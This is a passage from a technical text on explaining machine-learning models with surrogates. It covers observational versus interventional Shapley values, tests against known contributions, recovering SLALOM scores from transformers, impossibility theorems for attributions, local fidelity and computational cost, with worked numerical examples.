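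The result depends on how absent features are filled in. The "observational" version draws them from the distribution they have given the present features. Suppose $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of $\rho$. Knowing $x_1$ then changes the expected value of $x_2$ to $\rho x_1$, and the Shapley value of the first feature becomes

$$\phi_1 = \left(1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\right)x_1 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,x_2$$

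With correlation $\rho = 0.8$ and $x = (1, 0)$, the observational Shapley values are 1.4 and −0.4, although the model's two terms are 1 and 0. Interventional Shapley values equal these terms at any correlation. Observational Shapley values are guaranteed to recover additive models only if the features are independent.

In text, removing a word usually means deleting it. If a model is linear in its tokens, deleting a word lowers the output by exactly that word's weight, so the Shapley values equal the weights. If the weights depend on position, deleting the first word moves every later word forward and changes their contributions too. The derivation above then requires replacing the word with a placeholder, so that the other words keep their positions.

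Bordt and von Luxburg argue, contrary to Han and colleagues, that Shapley values don't perform local function approximation. At $x = (3, 2)$ the gradient for $x_1$ is 6, and the Shapley value of 4 has no particular relation to it. The disagreement is mostly about the word "local". KernelSHAP fits a linear function to altered versions of $x_0$, as Han and colleagues say, but these aren't necessarily close to $x_0$, because switching a feature off can move it a long way from its original value.

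### Tests against known contributions

Several research groups have tested explanation methods on models whose feature contributions they can calculate exactly. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, warn that such tests can easily use the wrong standard. Earlier studies compared the raw output of LIME and SHAP with the coefficients of a linear regression. But LIME rescales each feature before fitting, and SHAP measures contributions from a mean, so both can be right without matching the coefficients. Carmichael and Scheirer instead convert everything to contributions. For LIME, they undo the rescaling and multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. For SHAP, they add back the mean contribution.

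Their models could also contain joint effects of several features, which LIME and SHAP don't report separately. For each joint effect, they add up the explainer's contributions for the features involved and compare the total with the model's joint effect. Interventional Shapley values should pass this test exactly, because they divide the whole joint effect, minus its mean, among those features. Any error in SHAP's results therefore comes from approximating the Shapley values or the means.

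The table gives Carmichael and Scheirer's results for additive models (GAMs) and for neural networks with an additive structure. The error is the cosine distance between true and reported contributions, which is 0 if the two lists are proportional and 1 if they are perpendicular. SHAPR is a variant of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features. They didn't implement SHAPR for data with categorical features.

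| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston house prices | neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| HELOC | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
| HELOC | neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST (digit images) | neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

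SHAP's errors are close to zero on the tabular data, as the theorem predicts. Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse, but Bordt and von Luxburg's example with correlated features suggests why. SHAPR estimates the observational version of Shapley values, which credits a feature for what its value implies about other features.

LIME can recover linear models but makes large errors on GAMs because their curves lie outside LIME's linear class. For example, a good local line for the curve $x^2$ at $x = 3$ has a slope of 6. Multiplying that slope by the feature's value gives a contribution of 18, but the true contribution is 9. LIME may therefore do badly on this test even when it describes the model accurately near the input.

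Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 formulas with varying numbers of features and interactions. SHAP was again the most accurate, but every method's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the formulas. The researchers also found that a method's contributions can add up to nearly the right prediction even when the individual contributions are wrong.

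More recent benchmarks obtain a known answer in two ways. One is to build the model by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) do this in *XAI-Units*, which pairs synthetic datasets with neural networks whose weights they chose so that each network shows one known behaviour. The simplest network computes a weighted sum with a hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This is possible because $\max(x, 0) - \max(-x, 0) = x$. In other networks, features cancel each other or change each other's weights. While running the benchmark, Lee and colleagues found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implemented a method, the sort of error a test with a known answer can catch.

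The other approach is to train an additive model on real data and take the true parameters from the trained model. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained such a model with some pairwise interactions on a US health survey of 442,067 people to detect past heart attacks. They checked how closely SHAP's and LIME's feature rankings matched the model's own ranking by overall importance. This test is less strict than parameter recovery because a method can rank features correctly and still get the size of every effect wrong.

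### Recovering a SLALOM from five model calls

Leemann and colleagues prove that SLALOM also has the recovery property. If a model is a SLALOM with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and its output isn't the same for every text, $2V - 1$ model calls are enough to find all its scores, the same as the number of free parameters. The method uses one-token texts to find the value scores and two-token texts to find the importance scores.

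Suppose a hidden SLALOM knows only the words "funny", "warm" and "overlong", and five calls give these log odds:

| Text | Log odds |
|---|---|
| funny | 2.0 |
| warm | 2.0 |
| overlong | −2.0 |
| overlong, funny | −1.0 |
| warm, overlong | −1.2 |

A single token gets all the weight, so the first three outputs are the value scores. In a text of two tokens $\tau$ and $\theta$, the output is an average of their values. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on $\tau$ and $F$ the model's output. Then

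$$\alpha = \frac{F(\tau, \theta) - v(\theta)}{v(\tau) - v(\theta)}, \qquad s(\tau) - s(\theta) = \log\frac{\alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

The second formula follows from the softmax, in which the ratio of the two weights is $\exp(s(\tau) - s(\theta))$.

1. Take "funny" as the reference word. For "overlong" and "funny", the weight on "overlong" is $(-1.0 - 2.0)/(-2.0 - 2.0) = 0.75$. Its importance is therefore higher than that of "funny" by $\log(0.75/0.25) = 1.099$.
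2. "Warm" has the same value as "funny", so a text of these two words has log odds of 2.0 whatever their importance. "Warm" has to be paired with "overlong" instead. Its weight is $(-1.2 + 2.0)/(2.0 + 2.0) = 0.2$, so its importance is $\log(0.2/0.8) = -1.386$ relative to "overlong".
3. Adding the two differences gives the importance of "warm" relative to "funny", $-1.386 + 1.099 = -0.288$ (after rounding).
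4. The importance scores have to sum to 0. The differences from "funny" sum to 0.811, so "funny" has an importance of $-0.811/3 = -0.270$. "Warm" has −0.558 and "overlong" has 0.828.

The scores also predict outputs for texts that were not among the five calls. For all three words together, they predict log odds of −0.53, which is exact if the model is a SLALOM.

The theorem is correct, but the paper's formula reverses the sign of the importance difference, and the steps that combine the differences contain two related slips. With the reversed sign, "overlong" would have a third of the weight of "funny" instead of three times as much, and the predicted log odds for the pair would be 1.0 instead of −1.0.

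The method also shows why the theorem excludes constant models. If all tokens have the same value, every weighted average equals that value, so the model's output on any text gives no information about importance.

### Why small errors grow

Leemann and colleagues describe this method as numerically unstable and don't use it in practice. It is unstable because a real transformer is never exactly a SLALOM. For example, their four-layer BERT gives log odds of −2.6 for "worst" and −2.5 for "worst worst", while a SLALOM would give both texts the same output. Differences of this size act like noise in the calculation.

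Suppose the output for a pair is off by $\varepsilon$. The formula for $\alpha$ divides this error by the gap between the two values, $\Delta = v(\tau) - v(\theta)$. The logarithm then multiplies it by its derivative, $1/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$. For small errors, the error in the importance difference is therefore

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

The error in the importance difference between two tokens becomes large if their values are close together or if one token has nearly all the weight. In the BERT example, where $\varepsilon = 0.1$, "perfect" and "worst" have nearly equal weights and values of 2.5 and −2.6. Because the gap between the values is 5.1, the error in their importance difference is only 0.08. If the gap were 0.5, the error would be 0.8, enough to change the ratio of the weights by a factor of 2.2. With a gap of 0.2, an error of 0.1 could move the calculated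 weight from 0.5 to 1, and the importance difference would be infinite.

Extreme weights cause the same problem even when the values are far apart, because the output nearly equals the dominant token's value and so contains little information about how dominant that token is. With a gap of 5.1 and a weight of 0.98, an output error of 0.1 changes the importance difference by about 1, or by far more if it pushes the weight towards 1.

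Errors in the outputs for single tokens add to this. If all three outputs have independent errors of the same typical size, the error in the importance difference is 22% to 41% larger than the formula gives. If a token needs a second reference, like "warm" in the example, its importance estimate also includes the error in the difference between the two references.

Choosing the pairs better removes part of the problem. If the tokens with the highest and lowest values both serve as references, every other token can be paired with whichever is further from it in value. The gap is then always at least half the full range of values, and the number of calls is still $2V - 1$. This does not help with extreme weights. Leemann and colleagues instead use many more texts than parameters and minimise the squared error over all of them, so that no score depends on a single output.

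### SLALOMs recovered from trained transformers

To test recovery on trained models, Leemann and colleagues created a dataset that follows a known SLALOM. They selected 200 words from film reviews and derived the value scores from how often each word occurs in positive and negative reviews. The importance scores depended on the value scores, with some random variation. They sampled texts of 1 to 30 words, with every length and every word equally likely, and drew each label at random according to the SLALOM's log odds. They then trained transformers on this data, fitted a SLALOM to each one and compared it with the original.

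The table shows mean squared errors multiplied by 10,000, averaged over five runs. "Outputs" is the error in log odds on 200 test texts, and "scores" is the error in the parameters.

| Layers | DistilBERT outputs | DistilBERT scores | BERT outputs | BERT scores | GPT-2 outputs | GPT-2 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 0.2 | 54.0 | 1.1 | 94.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 9.4 | 0.3 | 36.8 | 1.7 | 165.2 |
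| 6 | 0.1 | 12.4 | 1.1 | 83.0 | <0.1 | 56.9 |
| 12 | <0.1 | 28.7 | <0.1 | 39.4 | <0.1 | 38.5 |

The largest error in the importance scores, for the two-layer GPT-2, corresponds to a typical error of 0.13, which changes a token's relative weight by about 14%. In every case the error in the scores is at least 30 times the error in the outputs. We would expect this from the analysis of noise, since quite different scores can produce nearly the same outputs. A close match in outputs is therefore weak evidence that the scores are equally accurate.

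The output errors are smaller than seems possible with 200 words. The training set had 400,000 examples, each with one yes-or-no label. Standard statistical theory implies that even an ideal unbiased method that estimates $k$ parameters from $n$ such labels would have an average squared error of at least about $4k/n$ in the log odds. With 200 words there are 399 parameters, so this limit is about 0.004, more than 20 times the largest output error in the table. The experiment also allowed smaller vocabularies, which would lower the limit, and errors can be smaller still if the true log odds hardly vary between texts. The absolute size of the errors therefore warrants caution.

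The experiment also can't be fairly compared with the one on linear data, in which transformers failed to respond to extra copies of "perfect". Those transformers had only 25,000 training examples, a sixteenth as many, and were tested on texts very unlike their training texts, whereas the SLALOM test texts came from the same distribution as the training data. The results show that transformers can learn a SLALOM well enough for a fitted surrogate to recover its scores. Testing whether they learn SLALOMs more easily than linear models would require training and testing both in the same way.

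### The model's parameters and the data's

The SLALOM experiment compares the fitted scores with those that generated the data, so it tests both whether the transformer learned the relation in the data and whether the surrogate recovered what the transformer learned. Han and colleagues' condition covers only the surrogate's recovery. In their WHO test, for example, the gradients recovered the regression's weights, whether or not those weights describe the real causes of life expectancy.

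Another experiment by Leemann and colleagues shows what happens when the first step fails. They applied KernelSHAP to models trained on the linear data, in which "perfect" has a true weight of 1.5, using texts consisting only of that word. If a model had learned the linear relation, each copy would have a Shapley value of 1.5 in a text of any length. A fully connected network with 400 hidden units came close. For BERT and GPT-2, the values were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

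This pattern follows from the transformers' nearly constant output. Identical copies must have equal Shapley values, and these must sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the empty text. Suppose a model has log odds of 6 for any number of copies and 0 for the empty text. Each of $n$ copies then has a Shapley value of $6/n$:

| Copies of "perfect" | Shapley value per copy | True weight in the data |
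|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Leemann and colleagues conclude that explanation methods based on additive models can no longer recover the true relation in the data when they explain transformers. This is correct, but the failure in this example comes from the trained model. The Shapley values divide the model's output correctly, and no accurate explanation of the model could show that each copy adds 1.5, because in this model it doesn't. SLALOM would describe the model better, with a value score of 6 and no effect of repetition, but it wouldn't recover the weight of 1.5 either.

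Studies that compare explanations directly with the data can't distinguish errors in the model from errors in the explanation. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) tests several statistical models on simulated data in which one feature has a true effect of $10(x - 0.5)$. It measures the average squared difference between this effect and the feature's Shapley value in each fitted model. A large difference could mean that the model learned the wrong effect or that the estimated Shapley value misrepresents the model. This ambiguity matters little when comparing statistical models, since users care about the final result, but it matters when testing explanation methods. Lee and colleagues therefore set their networks' weights by hand, pointing out that a correct answer derived from the data needn't be correct for an imperfectly trained model.

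With simulated data, researchers can separate the two steps by comparing the trained model's outputs with the true function. A chemist with real measurements of drug activity doesn't know the true function, but can plant a known effect in synthetic data of the same size and form, train the same architecture on it, and check whether the effect appears in the explanation. If it doesn't, an explanation of the model trained on the real measurements shouldn't be read as a list of chemical effects, even if it describes the model faithfully.

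## What the parameters mean when the model lies outside the class

Recovery guarantees don't apply to models outside the surrogate class, such as the film classifier, in which "funny" and "warm" interact. The linear fits gave "funny" a weight of 1.7, 1.48 or 1.67, depending on how they weighted the altered reviews. None of these is the true weight, because the classifier has no such parameter. Each is a weight in the linear model that best approximates the classifier in one neighbourhood, so its meaning depends on how far that approximation holds.

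### A good fit in one neighbourhood

Han and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem about this. They define the distance between a model $f$ and a surrogate class $G$ as the worst error of the best candidate:

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G} \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, x)$$

However well a surrogate fits in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least $d(f, G)$. The paper proves this by building a neighbourhood from the straight line between $x_0$ and the input where the surrogate's error is largest. The largest error on that line is therefore the surrogate's largest error anywhere, and by definition no member of the class has a largest error below $d(f, G)$.

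The distance from the film classifier to the class of linear surrogates is 0.3 in log odds. Any linear surrogate gives "warm" and "funny, overlong" the same total as "funny, warm" and "overlong", since both pairs contain each word once. The classifier's totals are 2.0 and 0.8. The surrogate's errors on these four texts must account for the difference of 1.2, so at least one error is 0.3 or more.

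Suppose someone only wants to know what happens when one word is deleted. A linear surrogate can fit the full review and its three single deletions exactly, with weights of 1.2, 0.8 and −1.6 and an offset of 0.8. But for "overlong" alone it predicts −0.8, while the classifier outputs −2.0, an error of 1.2, which is four times the minimum that the theorem guarantees.

The theorem concerns the worst input, which may be one nobody will ask about, and it doesn't establish how far from $x_0$ the errors begin. In practice, it means that no explanation is best until someone chooses a neighbourhood. Han and colleagues illustrated this with a neural network trained on the life expectancy data, by altering the features that each method ranked as least important. LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods that return weights times inputs did best when the alteration set features to zero, while gradients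 and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise.

### What an explanation rules out

An explanation that doesn't fit the model closely could still tell people something about the model's other predictions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines when it does. The definition starts from a background class $\mathcal{F}$, which represents what people already know about the model, for example that it is a decision tree with at most five levels. Unlike the surrogate class, the background class always contains the model.

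Learning the prediction $f(x_0)$ narrows $\mathcal{F}$ to the functions that make the same prediction, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Learning the explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the functions that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample $S$ of inputs,

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

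where $|_S$ denotes the combinations of predictions that the functions can produce on the sample. In other words, the explanation has to exclude some combination of predictions that was possible before. This is a low bar, since it is enough to restrict the predictions in a tiny region around $x_0$. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient.

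Even if a parameter's value excludes some functions, the reader may learn nothing from it about the model's behaviour. For example, a decision tree's output is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. A gradient of zero at $x_0$ excludes trees with a split exactly there, but shifting such a split very slightly produces a permitted tree with the same predictions on the sample.

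### Gradients and small wiggles

If the background class contains only linear functions, a gradient is as informative as possible, because the gradient and one output determine the whole function. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient becomes completely uninformative if the functions may deviate from a straight line by up to $\varepsilon$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. For example, $2x$ and $2x - 0.001\sin(5000x)$ never differ by more than 0.001, but their slopes at zero are 2 and −3.

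The proof works for any sample and any candidate function $g$ with the same output as $f$ at $x_0$. With probability one, some small ball around $x_0$ contains no sample point. Replacing $g$ with $f$ near the centre of the ball and joining the two smoothly inside it gives a function with the gradient of $f$ at $x_0$ and the predictions of $g$ at every sample point. Observing the gradient therefore rules out no combination of predictions at the sample points that was possible before.

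This result is about the gradient at a single point, and a surrogate fitted to a wider neighbourhood can do better on the same functions. If we add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input and fit a line to the model's outputs, a wiggle of size $\varepsilon$ can change the fitted slope by at most about $0.8\,\varepsilon/\sigma$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the slope is within 0.008 of the correct value. The reader still has to know that the model is nearly linear.

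For functions that need not be close to linear, limiting the size of the gradient doesn't help, because the gradient can still change arbitrarily fast. The gradient becomes informative if the reader also knows a limit $\beta$ on how much it changes per unit of distance. Then

$$\bigl|f(x) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0) \cdot (x - x_0)\bigr| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|x - x_0\|^2$$

Suppose a model with one feature has an output of 0 and a slope of 2 at $x_0$, and $\beta = 4$. If the feature increases by 0.5, the output must be between 0.5 and 1.5. If it increases by 1, the output can be anywhere from 0 to 4. For larger increases, even the sign of the output is uncertain. We can use the slope to make predictions about other inputs only if we know $\beta$.

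### Shapley values for trees and additive models

Günther and colleagues study interventional Shapley values on tables with continuous features. Unlike gradients, these values depend on outputs far from $x_0$, but they are still uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. They are computed from the model's mean output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A random sample almost surely contains no such point. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore put a tiny leaf around every sampled point, give each leaf any value, and adjust another region to restore the mean, all without changing the Shapley values.

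Shapley values are informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth. For example, suppose a tree has a single split on one feature, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The tree outputs 1 at 0.9, where the Shapley value is 0.3. With one feature, the Shapley value is the output minus the mean output, so the mean is 0.7. The tree therefore can't output 0 at both 0.1 and 0.5, because it would then output 0 on at least half of the range and its mean could not exceed 0.5. The output at 0.9 alone would not rule this out. A deep tree could output 0 in tiny intervals around both points and still have a mean of 0.7.

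Correlation between features can also make Shapley values uninformative. If two features are always equal, interventional Shapley values still use the model's outputs for unequal values, which never occur in the data. Günther and colleagues prove that in this case, if a function is constant on each grid cell and has a mean of zero, its Shapley values are uninformative about its predictions on the data.

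Their most surprising result is that Shapley values are uninformative for additive models whose components are trees of unlimited depth. Bordt and von Luxburg, who also co-wrote this paper, had already proved that Shapley values recover the components of an additive model. Both theorems are correct, because recovering a component's value at one point doesn't determine the rest of its curve.

In the earlier example $f(x) = x_1^2 + 2x_2$, the Shapley value of 4 at $x_1 = 3$ gives one point on the curve for $x_1$. If components are unrestricted, the curve could take any value at $x_1 = 4$. But if the reader knows that the component has the form $a x_1^2$ and that $x_1^2$ averages 5, then $9a - 5a = 4$, so $a = 1$, and one Shapley value determines the whole curve.

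Explaining more inputs adds points to the curve but doesn't determine its height between them. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations is still uninformative for the same unrestricted classes. People who plot Shapley values and see a curve are assuming that the component doesn't jump between the plotted points.

The framework covers tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future work. The argument about Shapley values doesn't apply directly to word deletion, because a text has finitely many versions and many of them share words with the original. In the film review, the three Shapley values and the full review's output together show that the empty text's output is 0, so the values are informative under the definition. But they provide only three equations for seven unknown outputs, too few to determine the model's output for the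 review without "funny".

### Inferring behaviour from attributions

People often want to use an attribution to answer a particular question, such as whether a higher credit score would improve a loan applicant's chances. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a hypothesis test. The user must decide from the attribution alone which of two behaviours the model has near the input, such as whether its output rises or falls with the feature. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false, each calculated for the model that makes it lowest.

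The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the output minus its average over a baseline. Linear means that in an additive model, each feature's score depends only on its own component. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as ReLU networks of reasonable size, then

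$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Random guessing achieves equality, so the attribution guarantees no advantage over guessing. The proof shows that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both. Changing the model far from the input changes its average, and therefore the attribution, without changing its behaviour near the input.

Even a simple model can receive a misleading score. Let $f(x) = x^2 - x$, where the feature averages 0 and its square averages 0.6. At $x = 1$ the output is 0 and the mean output is 0.6, so the attribution is −0.6. But the slope is 1, so increasing the feature raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is common among functions $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The attribution at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope with a probability between a quarter and a half. (The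 result requires the feature to average zero, a condition missing from the printed statement.)

Han and colleagues' theorem guarantees a failure in some neighbourhood, possibly a distant one. Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear methods can fail immediately around the explained input. Gradients, by contrast, can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes.

Experiments tested whether trained models behave better than the worst case, using ten networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explanations of 20 test examples per dataset. Varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range showed whether increasing it raised the output and whether the output depended on it much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks,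 but every method was close to guessing on images.

SHAP does poorly on the test of direction for a reason that has little to do with model complexity. The researchers predicted that increasing a feature would raise the output if its score exceeded a threshold. In a linear model, the Shapley value is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, so its sign matches the weight's only when the feature is above average. Dividing by $x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]$ would recover the weight, but the raw score would still fail the test. The poor results therefore show that people are mistaken to read the sign of a Shapley value as a direction, as they do in practice, but not how much information the values contain when read correctly.

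Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly. If its output can't change too steeply, enough random queries will almost certainly show whether the output depends on a feature. They calculate that about 20,000 model calls give a sensitivity above 90% for detecting a 1% change in output when ten features can each vary by 5%.

### Exploration, debugging and added guarantees

Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be a useful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. They are concerned about high-risk uses, where people expect to rely on the conclusions.

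An explanation can help a developer debug a model by suggesting what to test. The explanation of the newsgroup classifier listed "Posting", a word from the message headers, so a developer could delete that word from other messages and run the classifier again. The new outputs are evidence about the classifier even if the explanation was uninformative, and the developer doesn't have to test every word. A loan applicant who receives an explanation but can't run the model can't use it this way.

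Such a reader needs more information about the model or the explanation. A limit on a tree's depth is easy to check by looking at the tree. For gradients, Günther and colleagues propose reporting a radius $r$ and a number $\delta$ such that, within distance $r$ of the input, the gradient changes by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance. They prove that the gradient is then informative even if the model could be any function with continuous, bounded gradients. Someone still has to establish $r$ and $\delta$, and checking a finite number of points can't prove that the bound holds everywhere within that distance.

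Random testing can give a weaker guarantee without any assumption about smoothness. If a surrogate's log odds are within 0.5 of the model's on all of 300 fresh inputs from a neighbourhood, we can be 95% confident that they are within 0.5 on at least 99% of that neighbourhood. This guarantee holds only for the distribution the test inputs were drawn from. It does not count towards informativeness, which is defined to require certainty, but Günther and colleagues suggest extending the definition to high-probability arguments.

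### Measuring fidelity near the input

Researchers usually report a surrogate's local fidelity as an average over altered inputs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for example, measures it on altered inputs around each test instance. Han and colleagues say that, as far as they know, LIME implementations don't keep separate altered inputs for validation and testing, so a surrogate can overfit a small sample.

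Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, shows that an average can be misleading even on fresh inputs. He trained a neural network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points, and chose 50 inputs on its decision boundary. Around each one he fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 inputs altered with normal noise of width 1, and tested it on another 4,500. Disagreement is the mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities. Skill compares it with the disagreement of a constant prediction $r$, the network's average probability on the fitting inputs:

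$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(g, f)}{D(r, f)}$$

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than the constant.

| Distance from the explained input | Share of test inputs | Disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| all | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

Disagreement near the explained input was twice the average. At the 50 explained inputs themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. This barely affects the overall score because few test inputs are close to the explained one. Burger chose inputs on a curved decision boundary, where a logistic surrogate fits worst, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere.

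More features make the imbalance much worse. With ten features and the same noise, only about 1.5 in a billion altered inputs are within 0.3 of the original. LIME for text has a milder version of the problem. In a review of 100 distinct words, only about one altered text in 100 has a single deletion, while texts with half their words deleted still get half the weight of the original. A surrogate can therefore have a good average score but poorly predict the effect of deleting a single word, which is often what the reader cares about.

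Burger also tested how much the coefficients depend on sampling. He explained 250 predictions of a random forest trained on census data, using LIME's fitting procedure on neighbourhoods built from similar real records. Shuffling the feature values within a neighbourhood, which breaks the links between features, changed the top-ranked feature in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when he only redrew the records. Yet the squared error on nearby held-out records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066.

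With LIME's own sampling, the top feature differed from the one found with real records in 90% of cases, and the error rose to 0.017. Burger notes that this sampling differs in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show the cause.

Some altered inputs may also be impossible. In another test on the census data, adding normally distributed noise to five numerical features produced impossible values in 73% of samples, mostly negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between features didn't lower that percentage, but resampling nearby real records produced no impossible values. Burger recommends reporting the validity of the altered inputs, the sensitivity of the coefficients, and fidelity both near the input and overall, without combining them into one score.

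A narrower neighbourhood or a richer surrogate class can improve poor local fidelity. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) does both, drawing samples from a ball around the input and fitting a nonlinear surrogate made of joined linear pieces. Its errors were significantly lower than LIME's on every dataset and classifier tested, but readers have to understand several pieces instead of one list of weights.

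### Fidelity to the model and fidelity to the data

A surrogate that matches a model closely may still miss what makes the model accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network and a linear regression to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in those outputs. For the actual costs, the network accounted for 87% of the variance, the linear regression for 78%, and the surrogate for only 67%.

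On a large sample, no linear function can predict costs better than the best linear regression, so a linear surrogate, however high its fidelity, can't reproduce the network's advantage over linear regression. That advantage comes from the 8% of the variance in the network's predictions that the surrogate doesn't explain.

The surrogate's further drop from 78% to 67% is harder to explain. In least squares, fitting a linear model to the network's outputs gives the same result as fitting one to the costs and subtracting one fitted to the network's errors. If all the fits used the same inputs, a drop of 11 points would mean a linear correction could raise the network from 87% to 98%. That is implausible, so differences in how the two linear models were fitted or tested probably account for much of the drop.

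Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only homes from the middle 80% of the income distribution. A linear surrogate accounted for about 65% of the variance in the network's outputs, both in that range and in the top 10% of incomes. In the middle range, the network's typical error in predicting prices was 0.52 and the surrogate's was 0.72. In the top 10%, the network's error rose to 0.93 and the surrogate's only to 0.84. Measuring fidelity alone would therefore not have revealed that the network had become less accurate than the surrogate.

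An explanation that is exactly right about one model may not hold for another model trained on the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. In 68% of 77 public datasets, the feature with the highest SHAP importance changed from one trained model to another, although SHAP was correct for each model. To find out which features matter in the data, people would have to compare explanations of several models.

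## The cost of estimating a surrogate

A single explanation can take thousands of model calls, and comparing explanations of several models multiplies the computation. A surrogate's efficiency depends on how many times the model runs, how long each input is, whether the method needs backward passes, and how much computation it takes to fit the surrogate to the model's outputs.

A backward pass computes gradients by working through the network from output to input. It typically takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass and requires access to the model's weights. Leemann and colleagues point out that it also uses a lot of memory, because the software has to store the network's intermediate results.

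### Model calls for one text

The table gives the cost of explaining one classification of a text with 200 distinct tokens.

| Method | Model calls | Tokens per input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 200 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step | 200 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60 | 100 on average |
| LIME, default | 5,000 | about 100 on average |
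| Kernel SHAP, library default | 2,448 | about 100 on average |
| SLALOM, theoretical minimum | 399 | 1 or 2 |
| SLALOM-eff | 5,000 | 2 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 5,000 | 195 to 200 |

The number of calls can be a misleading measure of computation if the inputs differ in length. LIME's 5,000 altered texts contain about 500,000 tokens in total, while the 399 texts that would determine an exact SLALOM contain 598 tokens, three times as many as the original text.

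Explaining generated text takes more computation than explaining a classification. In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, Christoph Molnar estimates that Shapley values for one predicted token take at least a couple of hundred model calls. A question of 8 tokens with an answer of 6 has 48 scores, one for each pair of input and output tokens, and Molnar describes computing them one output token at a time. But if the model returns log probabilities for text it is given, a single call with an altered question followed by the original answer provides them for all six output tokens. According to Molnar, some commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude, don't provide log probabilities.

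He also suggests switching groups of tokens on and off together. If the 200-token text has 12 sentences, exact Shapley values for the sentences take 4,096 calls.

### Shapley values as a regression

Kernel SHAP relies on the fact that Shapley values solve a weighted regression. With $f(S)$ again the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present, and $N$ all $n$ tokens, the Shapley values are the scores $\phi_i$ that minimise

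$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} \frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} \Bigl(f(S) - f(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

subject to $\sum_i \phi_i = f(N) - f(\emptyset)$. The weight would be infinite for the empty text and the full text, so, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, the regression has to match those two outputs exactly.

In the three-word film review, the other six versions all have a weight of 1/6. The output for "funny" alone is 2.0, which suggests a score of 2.0. Removing "funny" from the full review lowers the output from 1.2 to 0.0, which suggests a score of 1.2. The average of the two is 1.6. The same calculation gives 1.2 for "warm" and −1.8 for "overlong". These scores sum to 1.0, but the constraint is that they sum to 1.2, so least squares adds 0.067 to each. The results, 1.67, 1.27 and −1.73, are the exact Shapley values.

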